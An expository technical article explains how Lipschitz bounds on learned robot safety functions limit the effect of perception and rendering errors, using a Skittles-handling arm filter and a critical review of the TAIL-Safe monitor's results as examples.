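# Lipschitz bounds on learned safety functions and the effect of perception errors

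## Learned safety functions and how perception errors reach them

A learned safety function is a neural network that takes in a description of a robot's situation, and often the action the robot is about to take, and returns a single number, the safety score. A negative score marks the input as unsafe, and the inputs that score zero or more make up the safe set. A safety filter is a program between the robot's controller and its motors that computes the score for each proposed action and substitutes another action when the score is too low.

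The network's input usually comes from cameras, so an error in the image can change the safety score enough to flip its sign. One defence is to cap the function's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The guarantee this gives for a robot depends on what the score measures and where the error arises.

A useful running example is the safety filter that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built for a Franka robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles, described in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. The arm can grasp the bag near its open end and lift it without spilling anything, but if it grasps the closed end and pulls up sharply, the Skittles pour onto the table. The filter has to allow the first motion and block the second.

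For some tasks an engineer can write the safety function by hand. For example, if a car must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m at the origin, the function can be x² + y² − 0.25, which is positive outside the obstacle and negative inside it. Nobody has a comparable formula for not spilling sweets from a soft bag, because it would need the bag's shape and the position of every sweet, and the cameras do not show the inside of the bag. The engineer would also need a model of the dynamics, which describes how the bag, sweets and gripper move together, and existing simulators handle such interactions poorly. The researchers therefore learned both the safety function and the dynamics from recordings. They collected 1,300 trajectories (1,000 of random motion, 150 of clean pickups and 150 of pickups that spilled) and labelled by hand the images that showed a failure.

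### Three kinds of safety function

Papers use the sign of a function to mark safety in at least three ways, and a Lipschitz bound on one kind of function does not necessarily hold for another.

The sign of a constraint function l, which many papers call the margin function, shows only whether the state has already failed. In the bag example, l is a classifier. Training penalises it when an image labelled safe scores below a small positive number δ, and when an image labelled as a failure scores above −δ. A positive score gives little assurance about the next second. For example, if the arm has just jerked the closed end of the bag upward and the sweets are sliding but still inside, the score is positive even though no action can now prevent the spill.

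A safety value function, V, looks ahead. It gives the worst constraint value along the future trajectory, on the assumption that the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. The method comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which failure is unavoidable. Its central equation is a recursion:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }

Here s is the present state, a an action and f(s,a) the state that follows. Say that the bag is intact, with l(s) = 0.6, but that even the best available action leads to a state with value −0.2. Then V(s) is the smaller of the two, −0.2, and the present state is already unsafe. If the best action led to a state with value 0.4, V(s) would be 0.4. Nakamura and colleagues solved the recursion approximately by reinforcement learning (trial and error, here inside a learned model of the world), with a discount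 factor γ below one that gives later steps less weight:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }

Discounting makes the solution unique, but it also mixes the present constraint value into the score. With the same present value of 0.6 and future value of −0.2, a γ of 0.9 gives −0.12, while a γ of 0.7 gives +0.04 and classifies a state that cannot avoid failure as safe. Discounted values therefore converge to those of the original recursion only as γ approaches one.

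In a simulated task from the same work, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one 28-step sequence, the constraint function l turned negative only in the final frame, when the red blocks lay flat, but the value function V had turned negative by step 14, as the blocks began to tip.

A control barrier function, usually written h, adds a limit on how fast the score may fall. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard form, in which at every state some control input must keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the system comes to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly h may drop, and at the edge it may not drop at all. A controller that always meets this condition keeps the system in the safe set. In discrete time, a common version requires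 the next score to be at least a fixed fraction of the present one. With a fraction of 0.9 and a score of 0.5, the next score must be at least 0.45. Of the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the proposed action.

The last two kinds overlap, since an exact safety value function meets the barrier condition throughout its own safe set. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that a constraint function generally does not. They also compared the two filter styles on the Skittles task, with 60 trials for each method. Both prevented every spill. With the filter that switches outright to a fallback controller, the arm never lifted the bag in 62% of trials. The barrier-style filter raised the rate of safe, completed pickups from 38% to 80%.

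### From the scene to the action

The filter that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy put on the arm is the standard example of a latent safety filter. A network compresses each image into a vector of numbers, called the latent vector, and the safety function takes that vector as input. The system repeats the following steps fifteen times a second, and an error can enter at each one.

1. A camera takes an image. In other systems a program renders one from a digital twin, a computer reconstruction of the scene. The image may contain glare or blur, or a rendering artifact such as a displaced object. It may also be accurate and still leave out what matters, as when the sweets are hidden inside the bag.
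2. An encoder turns the image into a vector, which had 544 entries in the block simulation. As Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, observes, sensor readings do not map directly onto a robot's physical state. The encoder can distort the scene or discard part of it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a safe state and an unsafe one share the same vector and the filter has to treat them alike. Capping a Lipschitz constant cannot help there, because the safety function receives identical inputs.
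3. A world model, a network that predicts how the vector will change, computes the next vector for the proposed action, and the value network scores it. Errors at this step come from training. When the researchers trained a world model for a simulated car on data without right turns, the resulting filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.
4. The filter compares the score with a threshold. In theory the threshold is zero. On the arm it was 0.3 and in the block simulation 0.4, and the researchers explain that practitioners choose positive thresholds to allow for numerical error and delay.
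5. If the score is above the threshold, the proposed action goes to the motors. Otherwise the fallback controller's action does. Scores of 0.31 and 0.29 can therefore produce quite different motions.

Perception error, the difference between the perception system's output and what is actually there, arises in the first two steps. The third step can increase or reduce the error, and a small remaining error can change the decision in the fourth.

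The whole chain worked fairly well on the real arm. The researchers trained a deliberately poor controller on demonstrations in which the arm lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the seal, that controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when the filter was on. In three of those four, only one Skittle fell. Fifteen runs is a small sample, and the result does not separate perception errors from errors of the world model or the value network. It does show that a score learned from images can carry information about a constraint that nobody wrote down. *When World Models Lie* (2026) starts from the same learned failure classifier, recursion and adjustable threshold.

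### Gaussian splatting and rendered views

Many of the rendered images now given to robots come from Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from ordinary photographs. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. Software first works out where each photograph was taken, which also produces a sparse cloud of 3D points. The method places a soft, semi-transparent ellipsoid, called a 3D Gaussian, at each point and gives it a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. An optimiser then adjusts these properties, and adds and removes ellipsoids, until rendered views match the photographs. The finished scenes in that paper contained between one and five million Gaussians.

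To draw a new view, the renderer projects the ellipsoids onto the image plane, sorts them by depth and blends their colours from front to back. If the front ellipsoid at some pixel has opacity 0.6 and the one behind it 0.5, the first contributes 60% of its colour. The second contributes 20%, because its opacity applies only to the 40% that the first lets through. The renderer can produce at least 30 high-definition frames a second.

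The optimiser matches colours and does not measure shapes, so a scene can look right while its geometry is slightly wrong. In *A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps*, Chen, Swann and colleagues (2024) describe a drone safety filter that computes the drone's distance to the ellipsoids without using the image or the encoder. They note a small gap between the splat's geometry and the true geometry, and add a buffer distance to cover it.

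Robots are trained on renders instead of real camera images mainly because gathering real demonstrations in every home is expensive and can be dangerous. *Splat2Act* (Ye, Jaganathan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a building interior from a 20- to 30-minute phone scan and generated pickup demonstrations in the reconstruction without anyone steering a robot. A general-purpose robot controller that had failed every pickup in the target scenes reached 62.5% success in the reconstructed scene after training, and 63.9% on a real robot over a subset of 12 tasks. Danger matters more for safety functions, because learning where failure begins requires examples of failure, which a rendered arm can produce repeatedly without harm.

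Some robots also act on rendered views while they work. In *Real-is-Sim* (Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the controller steers only a simulated arm in a splatted twin, and the real arm copies the simulated arm's joint positions. Images from real cameras correct the twin 60 times a second. When the controller runs on images, it receives renders of the twin, which an encoder reduces to 64 numbers. The controller gets the same kind of input in use as in training, from virtual cameras that can be placed anywhere, but any fault in the twin directly affects that input. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) combines such a live twin with a learned safety function, and argues that the function's Lipschitz continuity bounds the effect of small rendering artifacts on its predictions.

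### The Lipschitz constant

A function Q is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|Q(x) − Q(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes it as a measure of worst-case sensitivity. Suppose a safety score depends only on the height of the bag, and is 0.8 at 10 cm and 0.2 at 12 cm. The score changes by 0.6 over 2 cm, so the constant is at least 0.3 per centimetre. It is larger if the score changes more steeply between any other pair of heights.

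The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The Lipschitz constant depends on the choice of norm, so a constant quoted without its norms is close to meaningless. For example, Q(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has a constant of 5 under the Euclidean norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. Under the maximum norm, which counts only the largest change in any entry, its constant is 7, since raising both entries by 0.1 raises Q by 0.7. The difference between norms can be much larger for images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 values, and an error of 0.01 in every value has size 0.01 in the maximum norm but about 4.4 in the Euclidean norm.

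For a differentiable function on an open convex domain, the Lipschitz constant is the largest size that the gradient reaches there (strictly, its least upper bound). Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) state and prove this result in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*. Convexity matters because the straight line between any two inputs then stays inside the domain, and the change in output cannot exceed the steepest slope on that line times its length. The function x² has slope 2x, so its constant is 2 for inputs between 0 and 1, and 6 for inputs between 0 and 3. With several inputs, one measures the gradient in the dual of the norm used for the inputs. The gradient of 3x₁ + 4x₂ is (3, 4). The Euclidean norm is its own dual and gives 5. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, which gives 7, in agreement with the direct calculation.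 The theorem as stated does not cover networks built from ReLU units, which are very common, because the ReLU function is not differentiable at zero.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the functions in a chain gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole chain. If an encoder has constant 2 and the network that reads its vector has constant 3, the two together have a constant of at most 6, provided that both use the same norm for the vector between them. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) notes that the product need not be the smallest valid constant. For example, if the encoder doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next network returns three times the second entry of the vector, the constants are again 2 and 3. But the combination ignores the first input and multiplies the second by 1.5, so its true constant is 1.5. Multiplying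 the constants of the layers inside a single network leads to the same kind of overestimate, and Latorre and colleagues call this product easy to compute but rather loose.

On the Skittles arm, the path from image to score runs through the encoder, the world model and the value network. A bound on the value network alone limits the effect of an error only if the size of that error at the network's input is known. Limiting the effect of an error in the image also requires bounds on the encoder and the world model.

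## What a Lipschitz bound says about a safety decision

Suppose that the perception system reports an input x̂ when the correct input is x, and that the two differ by at most δ. Let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the safety function Q, for the same norm. The definition of the constant then limits the difference between the two scores:

|Q(x̂) − Q(x)| ≤ L · ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ L · δ

If the reported score Q(x̂) is above Lδ, the correct score is at least Q(x̂) − Lδ, which is still positive. If the reported score is below −Lδ, the correct score is at most Q(x̂) + Lδ, which is still negative. An error of size δ therefore cannot change the sign whenever

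|Q(x̂)| > L · δ

The filter already has the reported score, and L and δ are fixed in advance, so the check takes almost no computation. Dividing the score margin |Q(x̂)| by L gives the certified radius, and no input change smaller than that radius can alter the score's sign.

For example, Ahmed and Begum state a bound of L = 2.5 for their safety function. A score of 0.3 then has a certified radius of 0.3 / 2.5 = 0.12, and a score of −0.05 has a radius of 0.02. The bound also limits how close two inputs with very different scores can be. The function's training target is +1 at the end of a successful run and −1 at the end of a failed one, and scores that differ by 2 require inputs at least 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 apart. If a success and a failure end only 0.4 apart, their scores can differ by at most 1, so no function with this bound can match both targets.

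The certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the boundary, and the real distance may be much larger. For example, the function x² + y² − 0.25 describes the round obstacle of radius 0.5 m. Its steepest slope within 2 m of the origin is 4, so L = 4 in that region. A point 1 m from the centre scores 0.75 and gets a certified radius of about 0.19 m, although the obstacle's edge is 0.5 m away. The function √(x² + y²) − 0.5 describes the same obstacle with L = 1. It scores 0.5 at that point, so the certified radius is 0.5 m, exactly the distance to the edge. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that the certified radius is exact for any signed distance function, whose value is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other.

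A small certified radius is therefore weak evidence that a decision is fragile. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) treats robustness and certifiability as logically independent. A model may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, while a linear classifier has an exact certificate, but its radius may be tiny. The paper also points out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. If Q wrongly scores an input as safe, it also scores every input within the certified radius as safe.

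### Why the verdict can still flip

The filter acts on the sign of the score, which jumps at zero, so no positive Lipschitz constant L guarantees a minimum distance between inputs that get opposite verdicts. With L = 2.5, inputs that score 0.001 and −0.001 can be as little as 0.0008 apart. If L is lowered to 0.1, inputs with those scores must be at least 0.02 apart, but inputs that score 0.00001 and −0.00001 can still be as close as 0.0002.

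Brau and colleagues point out that no classifier that changes its answer can be Lipschitz, because every Lipschitz function is continuous and a classifier's answer jumps at its decision boundary. When people call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that its score is Lipschitz. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) similarly conclude in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that a model cannot be robust at every input unless it gives the same answer everywhere, because some inputs would otherwise lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary.

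A bound on the score therefore still allows sudden flips in the verdict, but only for inputs where |Q| ≤ Lδ. With L = 2.5 and δ = 0.05, an error can flip the verdict only when the reported score lies between −0.125 and 0.125.

How much this helps depends on how often the robot is inside the band. A safety filter matters most when the robot approaches the edge of the safe set, and the score must pass through the band on the way there. The Skittles filter decides fifteen times a second, so even a modest fluctuating error could switch control between the main controller and the fallback several times in one second.

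The band can also be wider than necessary. Where Q rises by only 0.5 per unit of input, an input 0.2 from the boundary scores 0.1 and falls inside the band, even though an error of 0.05 could not move it across the boundary. The filter uses only the worst-case slope, so it has to treat this input as doubtful.

### Tightening the threshold

A filter can allow for the band by accepting an action only if

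Q(x̂) ≥ L · δ

in place of Q(x̂) ≥ 0. The correct score is then at least Q(x̂) − Lδ, which is zero or more. Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, use this condition for robots that estimate their state from noisy measurements, and prove in one line that the true state is safe whenever the estimate meets it.

The error bound can change with time. In *Observer-based Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems*, Wang and Xu (2021) subtract L·M(t), where M(t) is a known limit on the estimation error at time t. If that limit starts at 0.2 and shrinks by a factor of e every second, then with L = 2.5 the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.07 in two seconds. They also note that L need only be valid on the safe set widened by the largest possible error, so it can be smaller than a bound over all inputs. Both papers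 add error terms to the controller to keep the estimate above the threshold as the robot moves.

Under the stricter rule, a small change in score can still flip the decision. With a threshold of 0.125, the filter passes an action that scores 0.126 and blocks one that scores 0.124. But every action it passes now has a correct score of at least zero, so a flip can interrupt the robot's work but cannot let through an action that Q would have rejected on the correct input.

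With this threshold, the filter also blocks some safe actions. An action whose correct score is 0.2 may have a reported score as low as 0.075, and the filter then blocks it. Only actions with a correct score of at least 2Lδ, here 0.25, are sure to pass. That minimum rises in proportion to both L and δ. If the highest score is 1 and L = 2.5, an error bound above 0.4 puts the threshold above 1, and the filter blocks every action.

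If the value network on the Skittles arm had a Lipschitz bound of 2.5, the filter's threshold of 0.3 would cover input errors of up to 0.12. With a bound of 25, it would cover errors of only up to 0.012. Without a bound, the size of error it covers is unknown.

Leino and colleagues handle the band in image classifiers by adding an "abstain" output, which the network selects whenever the leading class's margin is too small to guarantee that it would still lead after an error of size ε. Applied to a single safety score, the rule would output "safe" above Lε, "unsafe" below −Lε, and "abstain" in between. Any input labeled "safe" would then be more than 2ε from any input labeled "unsafe". A safety filter has to send some action to the motors, so the tightened threshold in effect counts abstentions as unsafe.

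A model can satisfy a robustness requirement and still be useless. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstains on every input meets their definition. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) found a similar limit in their training method. The method takes the desired radius as a setting, and if the radius is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function. A safety function that always returns 1 has L = 0 and never changes its verdict, but it would never stop the arm from spilling a bag.

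### Why a small L means little by itself

Dividing every score by ten lowers the Lipschitz bound L without making anything safer. A bound of 2.5 becomes 0.25, and a score of 0.3 becomes 0.03. The certified radius is still 0.03 / 0.25 = 0.12, and every verdict at the zero threshold stays the same.

Béthune and colleagues use this argument to show that capping a network's Lipschitz constant at 1 limits how steep the score is but not the shape of the decision boundary. Any network with a finite constant L can be divided by L, which gives a network with a constant of at most 1 and the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness. They trained one such network to reproduce a Koch snowflake, a boundary that is almost a fractal. They trained another on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with randomly assigned labels, and it reached 99.96% accuracy. Since random labels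 contain no pattern to learn, the network must have memorised the photographs.

Without L, a large score margin is also uninformative. Brau and colleagues note that an ordinary network can have a far larger margin than a capped one at the same input and still lose it after a much smaller change in the input. A useful report of a safety function's stability therefore needs either the scores and L on the same scale or the certified radii. The input error that a threshold covers also depends on L. A threshold of 0.3 covers an error of 0.12 when L = 2.5. If the function is divided by ten, L falls to 0.25 and the same threshold covers 1.2, because the filter has become much stricter.

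Capping L during training is different from rescaling a finished network. If the training targets are fixed at +1 and −1, a network that shrinks all its scores to meet the cap will miss the targets. Its scores have to change more gradually between safe and unsafe examples, and it may fit some of them less well. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on image classifiers in *LiST*. Among networks trained under different caps, the one whose confidence best matched its accuracy had a cap of about 32. When they instead multiplied the scores of a finished network with a cap of 1, the best factor was about 1.85. They attribute most of the gap to the much lower accuracy of the network capped at 1.

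### Where the certificate comes from

The method comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's output. Brau and colleagues trace the Lipschitz explanation to Szegedy and colleagues, who treated a network as a chain of operations, bounded how much each could amplify a change, and found that the bounds were very large.

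Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave what they describe as the first formal robustness guarantee for individual inputs. An image classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. For each rival class, they divide the gap between the winning score and the rival's score by the steepest slope of that gap in a ball around the image. The smallest result, capped at the ball's radius, is a distance within which the predicted class cannot change. They preferred a local slope because a good classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them, so a single global constant reflects only the sharp parts. In their experiments, the local slope bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

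Tsuzuku and colleagues turned to the global constant because it is much cheaper to bound. Their certificate is

radius = (winning score − best rival score) / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because an input change can lower the winning score and raise the rival at the same time. L limits the Euclidean length of the change in the score vector per unit of input change. A score change of length 1 can, at worst, lower the winning score by 0.71 and raise the rival by 0.71, which closes the gap by √2, or about 1.41. With L = 1, scores of 3 and 1 therefore give a radius of 2 / √2, or about 1.41. A safety function has only one score, which it compares with a fixed zero, so the √2 disappears and the radius is |Q| / L.

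They also examined why certified radii are often so small. For a small network trained in the ordinary way, the main reason was a loose calculation of L. They estimated that the computed bound was about 40 times the true global constant. Using the local constant instead of the global one would have increased the radius by a factor of only 1.13, and the smallest change with which an attack fooled the network was 1.82 times larger still. Better methods of calculation can recover some of the lost radius. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, published in 2025, gave certified radii 6.14 times larger on average than the simplest bound did.

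Training also helps. Leino and colleagues proved that if a classifier can be certified on a finite set of inputs using local constants, another classifier gives the same answers on that set and can be certified there using one global constant. They trained a network for certification as well as accuracy, and it was both correct and certified at a radius of 1.58 on 63% of a standard set of handwritten digits. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network for other data.

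### Related properties that are easy to confuse with it

A small enough change in the input changes a continuous score by as little as one likes, but continuity alone does not determine how small the input change must be. For example, let Q(x) be √x for x ≥ 0 and −√|x| for negative x. This function is continuous, but it has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit near zero. An input with a score of 0.1 is 0.01 from the boundary at x = 0, and an input with a score of 0.01 is only 0.0001 from it. If the score had a Lipschitz constant of L = 2.5, those inputs would be at least 0.04 and 0.004 from the boundary.

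A function with a **Lipschitz gradient** has a limit on how fast its slope changes, not on the slope itself. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its gradient is not Lipschitz because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The gradient of x² is Lipschitz, since its slope changes at a constant rate of 2, but x² has no Lipschitz constant over the whole number line because it keeps getting steeper.

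The difference affects a proof by Ahmed and Begum. When their score is negative, a recovery controller moves the proposed action by a step of 0.05 in the direction in which Q rises fastest. To show that a small enough step raises the score, they use the inequality

|Q(s, a + Δa) − Q(s, a) − ∇Q · Δa| ≤ (L/2) · ‖Δa‖²

and justify it by the Lipschitz continuity of Q. The inequality actually needs a Lipschitz gradient, with L as the gradient's constant. Suppose Q rises at a slope of 2.5 for a distance of 0.01 and then falls at the same slope. Its Lipschitz constant is 2.5, and the inequality would promise a gain of about 0.12 from a step of 0.05. The score really rises by 0.025 and then falls by 0.1, a net loss of 0.075. Their network uses smooth activation functions, so its gradient may well have a Lipschitz constant on the inputs that matter, but that constant is a separate number from 2.5.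 The gap affects the recovery step and leaves the sign-preservation inequality intact.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the inputs it calls safe with 90% confidence are safe. A calibrated model can still change its answer abruptly, as long as it is right often enough on both sides of the change. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. Chiron and colleagues point out that this divides both the margin and L by T, so it can correct the calibration without changing any certified radius.

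A safety function can rank inputs well and still be poorly calibrated. Ahmed and Begum's function ranks a random safe input above a random unsafe one 99.3% of the time, yet they report an expected calibration error of 0.37. By the usual definition, that is an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The gap is large, although they call the calibration reasonable, and anyone who reads the scores as probabilities of success could be badly misled.

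**Probabilistic certificates.** Randomized smoothing gives a certified radius without a bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. With two classes, if the winning class has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

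radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25, a vote of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and a vote of 99% gives 0.58.

The formula is closely related to |Q| / L. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Dividing the score Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the same radius. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from random samples. With 100,000 samples per image, Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius that was too large. This chance comes from the sampling and doesn't measure how often a camera makes an error of a given size.

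The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so a robot would have to act on that vote to benefit. The original network's decision may still flip within the radius. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds in their experiments, while a filter running fifteen times a second has about 0.07 seconds for each decision. Using fewer samples takes less time but certifies smaller radii. However, smoothing works with networks of any size and design. In 2019 it certified 49% of a sample of ImageNet photographs as both correct and stable at a radius of 0.5.

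## The TAIL-Safe robot monitor and its claim about rendering artifacts

TAIL-Safe is a program that monitors a robot arm run by a learned controller and corrects the controller's actions when a learned safety function scores them below zero. Ahmed and Begum presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. The safety function depends on renders of a live digital twin, and they argue that the function's Lipschitz continuity stops small faults in those renders from suddenly changing whether an action is rated safe.

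The controller, called a policy, learned by imitation from 45 demonstrations of each of two tasks, in which the researchers guided a Franka arm by hand. In one task the arm picks a particular candy out of a cluttered workspace, and in the other it moves an object into a bowl. Such policies often fail when an object is a few centimetres from its usual place, because small errors at each step add up. TAIL-Safe leaves the policy unchanged and predicts, twenty times a second, whether the policy will finish the task. "Unsafe" here means that the policy will probably fail, even if the failure would harm nothing.

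### Three scores and their fusion

The researchers wanted a measure of how well things are going at each moment that would work for any task with a grasp in it. They compute three scores between 0 and 1:

- Visibility depends on how close the target object is to the centre of the wrist camera's image. A point on the object counts 1 at the centre, 0.5 halfway to the edge and 0 at the edge, and the score is the average over all points.
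- Recognizability depends on how closely the view resembles the demonstrations. The policy's own encoder turns the view into 128 numbers, and the program measures how far they lie from the demonstrations' average, relative to the spread of the demonstrations. The score falls as that distance grows.
- Graspability compares the pose that the gripper would have after the proposed action with a set of good grasps, and takes the best match.

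A small network called WeightNet combines the three into one number, h:

h = w₁·visibility + w₂·recognizability + w₃·graspability − τ

The weights add up to 1, and τ is a learned threshold. The weights have to change with the state because the gripper unavoidably blocks the camera's view just before a grasp. If the three scores at that moment are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and τ is 0.65, equal weights give h = −0.05, but weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give h = 0.14.

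With equal weights, h recognised none of 152 successful runs as safe. With the learned weights, it recognised all 152 and detected 116 of 118 failed runs. These figures may overstate h's performance on new runs, because Ahmed and Begum give the same counts, 152 and 118, for the runs on which they trained WeightNet. Their project page, however, describes the 270 runs as held out from training.

### From a momentary score to a forecast

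The safety function Q extends h into the future by a recursion:

Q(s,a) = min{ h(s,a), γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) }

Here s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the action the policy chooses there, and γ is 0.99. The researchers compute training targets backwards from the end of each recorded run, starting with +1 for a success or −1 for a failure.

This recursion follows the policy, while the one for the Skittles arm took the best available action at each step. A different controller might therefore succeed from a state with a negative score. The discount also works differently. Here, a present value of 0.6 and a future value of −0.2 give a negative score for any positive γ, because multiplying by γ cannot change the sign. In the Skittles recursion, the same two values gave +0.04 with a γ of 0.7.

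However, discounting reduces the score margin early in a run. A run that will succeed 100 steps from now has a target of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, no matter how well it is going. With a Lipschitz bound of 2.5, a score of 0.37 has a certified radius of 0.15. In two runs that Ahmed and Begum plot, the demonstrated action scored 0.29 and 0.31 at the start and 0.32 and 0.34 ten steps later, which is almost the same growth that discounting alone would produce.

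### The live twin and the recovery controller

Training Q requires examples of failure, so the researchers generated them in a Gaussian-splatting digital twin. They took 100 photographs of the scene in about five minutes and reconstructed it in about fifteen. They then ran the policy in the twin about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 cm, rotating them by up to 30°, adding noise and pushing the robot towards the edge of the safe set. About 40% of the runs failed.

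While the real arm works, software locates each tracked object in the wrist camera's colour and depth images ten times a second and moves that object's ellipsoids in the twin to match. The background stays fixed. The policy and the safety scores both use renders of the updated twin, while contact, friction and inertia come from the real robot.

The network for Q takes 157 numbers: the 128 visual features, 21 that describe the arm's own configuration, and 8 for the proposed action. If the score is zero or more, the action goes to the motors unchanged. If it is negative, the recovery controller repeats the uphill step of 0.05 that the previous section described:

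a ← a + 0.05 · ∇Q / ‖∇Q‖

The controller clips the result to the arm's limits and stops once the score reaches zero or after ten steps. It needed 2.3 steps on average.

The idea comes from a theorem that Nagumo published in 1942. A system stays inside a set if its velocity at every point on the boundary points inward or along the boundary. Checking this condition requires a model of the dynamics, which TAIL-Safe does not have. Ahmed and Begum use the gradient of Q instead and call the method heuristic.

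The gradient is useful only if Q rises towards good actions. A second training term, called energy shaping, penalises Q(s,a) whenever it exceeds 1 − α‖a − a*‖, where a* is the action from a successful run. If α were 2, an action 0.1 away from a* would have a ceiling of 0.8. The term is meant to shape Q into a hill around each successful action, so that the recovery controller can follow the gradient up towards that action.

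### Success rates with and without the monitor

The researchers tested both tasks with displaced and rotated objects and unusual starting positions. They report 200 simulated and 50 real trials for each condition.

| Task | Success without monitor | Success with monitor | Recoveries per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy, simulated | 20.0% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Bowl, simulated | 23.3% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Candy, real arm | 25.0% | 100% | 0.80 |
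| Bowl, real arm | 20.0% | 100% | 0.85 |

The improvement is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact success rate is less certain. At 95% confidence, 50 successes in 50 trials are still compatible with a true rate of about 94%.

Some of the percentages imply fractions of a trial, since 23.3% of 200 trials is 46.6 and 25% of 50 is 12.5. Seven successes in 30 trials would give 23.3%, so the researchers may have run fewer trials without the monitor than they state.

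Runs of the simulated candy task with the monitor averaged 0.63 recoveries, so at least 37% of them had none. The monitor changed nothing in those runs, yet all of them succeeded, while only 20% of runs without the monitor did. Perhaps the two conditions had different starting positions, or the average counts something other than interventions. Either way, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the corrections.

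Ahmed and Begum also report two different average warning times before failure, 410 milliseconds in the main text and 23 milliseconds in an appendix. The robot takes a new action every 50 milliseconds, so a 23-millisecond warning would leave no time for another action. They report that Q marked 0.84% of unsafe states as safe, but in a separate count, Q labelled all 18,844 unsafe states correctly.

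### What the Lipschitz constraint contributed

TAIL-Safe introduces the Lipschitz constraint on Q mainly to steady the recovery controller. It argues that if Q changed sharply, a tiny change in the action could greatly change Q's gradient, and the arm would receive erratic corrections. A Lipschitz bound alone still allows the gradient to jump, as it does for |x| at zero, but the network's smooth Softplus activations prevent this.

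They also hoped that the constraint would let Q interpolate, so that a point between two safe examples would probably be safe too. The bound supports this over short distances. If L is 2.5, two inputs that each score 0.3 have a certified radius of 0.12. Every point on the line between them must therefore score above zero if they are less than 0.24 apart. At larger distances, the score may dip below zero in the middle.

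To measure what each part of the training added, the researchers ran the recovery controller from 200 unsafe states for up to 200 steps, each of length 0.2.

| Training of Q | Recovered | Average gradient | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20% | 0.036 | 170 |
| Lipschitz constraint | 35% | 0.041 | 67 |
| Lipschitz constraint and energy shaping | 100% | 0.802 | 2 |

The constraint raised the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, and energy shaping raised it by another 65. The average gradient of the unconstrained network was only 0.036, far below the cap of 2.5, so its main problem seems to have been flatness, which a cap on steepness does not fix. The paper does not test energy shaping without the constraint, so the finished system might recover just as well without the constraint. For caps between 1.5 and 3.0, the paper reports underfitting at the low end and oscillation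 at the high end, but it gives no success rates for these trials.

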